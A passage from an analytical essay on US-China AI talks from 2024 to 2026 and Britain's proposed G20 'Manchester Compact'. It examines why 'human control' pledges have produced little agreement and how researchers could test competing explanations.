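The talks between the United States and China look more like the laboratory experiments because they involve only two governments. The Biden administration held one official meeting on AI with China, in Geneva in May 2024. Ryan Hass, a former White House official, calls it "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), because neither side had prepared properly and they arrived with different ideas of the agenda. This is the clearest procedural failure in either case, and better preparation might have prevented it. But the meeting failed because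 the officials had not agreed on what to discuss, rather than because either side had conceded too early.

Presidents Trump and Xi announced in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would resume an official dialogue on AI. After the two met again in Washington in September, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The governments had already promised the dialogue, so the channel was apparently the main addition in four months.

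After the US and China met again in Shenzhen in November, officials gave three versions of what the leaders had agreed. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports the first two, and Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports the third.

| Who | What they said | What it covers | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| President Trump | The two countries need some "joint guardrails" | Unspecified | His own remarks |
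| China's government | The two countries should keep AI "always under human control" | AI in general | China's account of the talks |
| US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI | Military decisions | His own remarks |

No written statement released after the talks included the agreement that Bessent described. His version and China's would also require different things. A country could keep people involved in every military decision and still let an AI system run a power grid unsupervised. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", since an officer who approves 100 machine-selected targets in ten minutes is involved in every decision but may not control any of them.

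### Why the two governments have agreed on so little

The US and Chinese governments both fear that terrorists will misuse AI. Brookings describes its long-running unofficial dialogue with Chinese experts as based on mutual interest rather than mutual trust. That kind of interest was enough for a channel for communicating about incidents, which requires neither side to give up an advantage.

Limits on AI development would require much more. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump has resisted stronger regulation because it could let China overtake the United States, and says the leading nation "wins". The United States accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models, while China accuses the United States of trying to build a monopoly.

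It is easy to confuse a government that distrusts its rival with one that prefers no agreement. A government that is merely distrustful would sign a limit if it were certain its rival would comply, but one that expects to win a race would still refuse. If the United States expects 60 points from an unrestrained race and 50 from a limit that both countries keep, even perfect inspections would not persuade it to sign. Trump's remarks suggest that the American position rests at least partly on expecting to win, though politicians may say such things to gain leverage in negotiations. China's wish for fewer export controls suggests that it might accept some limits in return for chips, but it has not publicly offered this.

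The best-known American proposals for cooperation don't offer the chips either. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in AI development and said that a global one would need China's cooperation. He also wanted to keep the restrictions on selling China the most advanced chips. In terms of the A and B example, B would have to open its data centers while A conceded nothing on chips. China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

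Leaving chips out could be a missed trade, but both governments know the trade is possible and what the other wants, so they did not overlook it by settling too early. There is also little sign so far that secrecy has stopped them. If it had, one would expect a dispute over inspections, like the one that occupied the nuclear test-ban talks for years, and nothing the two governments have announced suggests they have gotten that far. Distrust therefore best explains why they have done so little about shared dangers, while a preference for racing better explains why they have not limited development itself.

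### Does "human control" close the discussion?

Wording that everyone accepts can lead negotiators to stop looking for a better agreement, just as an even split can. Once two presidents have announced that humans will stay in control of AI, both can claim success, and their officials have less reason to ask what that control would require.

A general statement about AI risk can also help later bargaining. In an Associated Press story that ABC News carried before the September summit, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University said that a formal agreement might be "near impossible", but that the leaders only needed to create political space by acknowledging the risks to both countries. Officials in either country may find it hard to propose anything until their leader has said that the subject matters. Because a general statement commits nobody to anything specific, neither side gives up a concession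 it might want to trade later.

Campaigners and governments have used the phrase "meaningful human control" in talks on autonomous weapons for more than a decade. In January 2026, delegations were still arguing about whether to prohibit weapons that do not allow for such control, or for the "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in the experts' draft, so the phrase did not close the discussion. It helped produce detailed text but did not persuade any opponent to accept a binding rule.

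The wording on human control between the United States and China has become broader but less firm. Bessent's version covers all military decisions, whereas the affirmation that Presidents Biden and Xi made in 2024 covered only nuclear ones, but his version appears only in his own description. For now, "human control" looks more like a placeholder than a premature settlement, because each side still has nearly everything left to trade. That would change if the leaders repeated the phrase at every summit without assigning anyone to define it. Officials in the AI dialogue announced in September could work on a definition, perhaps starting with the case of the officer and the 100 targets.

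### The Manchester Compact as a test

On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to agree on a "Manchester Compact". The UK Prime Minister's Office lists four subjects for the compact in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026): human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

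Explanations for the earlier talks all suffer from hindsight, because anyone who knows that Geneva ended with "elaborate" can find a reason for it in the preceding years. With the Compact, researchers can write down their expectations before the outcome is known. The date and the subjects are already set, and the G20 includes the United States, China and Russia and works by consensus.

It is also a good test of premature closure because an easy text is available from the first day. American and Chinese officials both endorsed some form of human control in November, so a declaration containing little else might satisfy nearly everyone. Britain has a reason to accept one, because a failed summit would leave Burnham with neither international principles nor a dedicated British AI bill. He has indicated that the principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises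 international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

The competing explanations lead to different expectations.

| If the main obstacle is | One would expect |
|---|---|
| Early concession and missed trades | Most governments accept an early draft, few propose alternatives afterward, and officials later identify a package that all of them would have preferred |
| Secrecy | Agreement on oversight and beneficial use, but disputes over what independent checkers would see |
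| Distrust | Governments accept duties that they can carry out alone, and refuse those that depend on a rival's compliance |
| A preference for no binding agreement | The same governments reject one weaker version after another, even when others offer something in return |

To tell these apart, researchers would need the dated drafts, each government's ranking of the four subjects, and a record of any packages delegations proposed. Governments rarely publish such documents. Britain could deposit its own with an archive that releases them after a few years, and ask other delegations to do the same. Without these documents, outsiders could still record forecasts about the final wording and which governments will sign.

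One summit would change a careful observer's mind only so far. Suppose she thinks there is a 25% chance that missed trades are the main obstacle. She expects the final text to stay close to the first draft with a probability of 70% if they are, and 30% if they are not. If the text does stay close, her estimate should rise to

(0.25 × 0.7) / (0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3) ≈ 44%.

She would have to choose those probabilities before Britain circulates its first draft, because afterward she could too easily pick numbers that fit.
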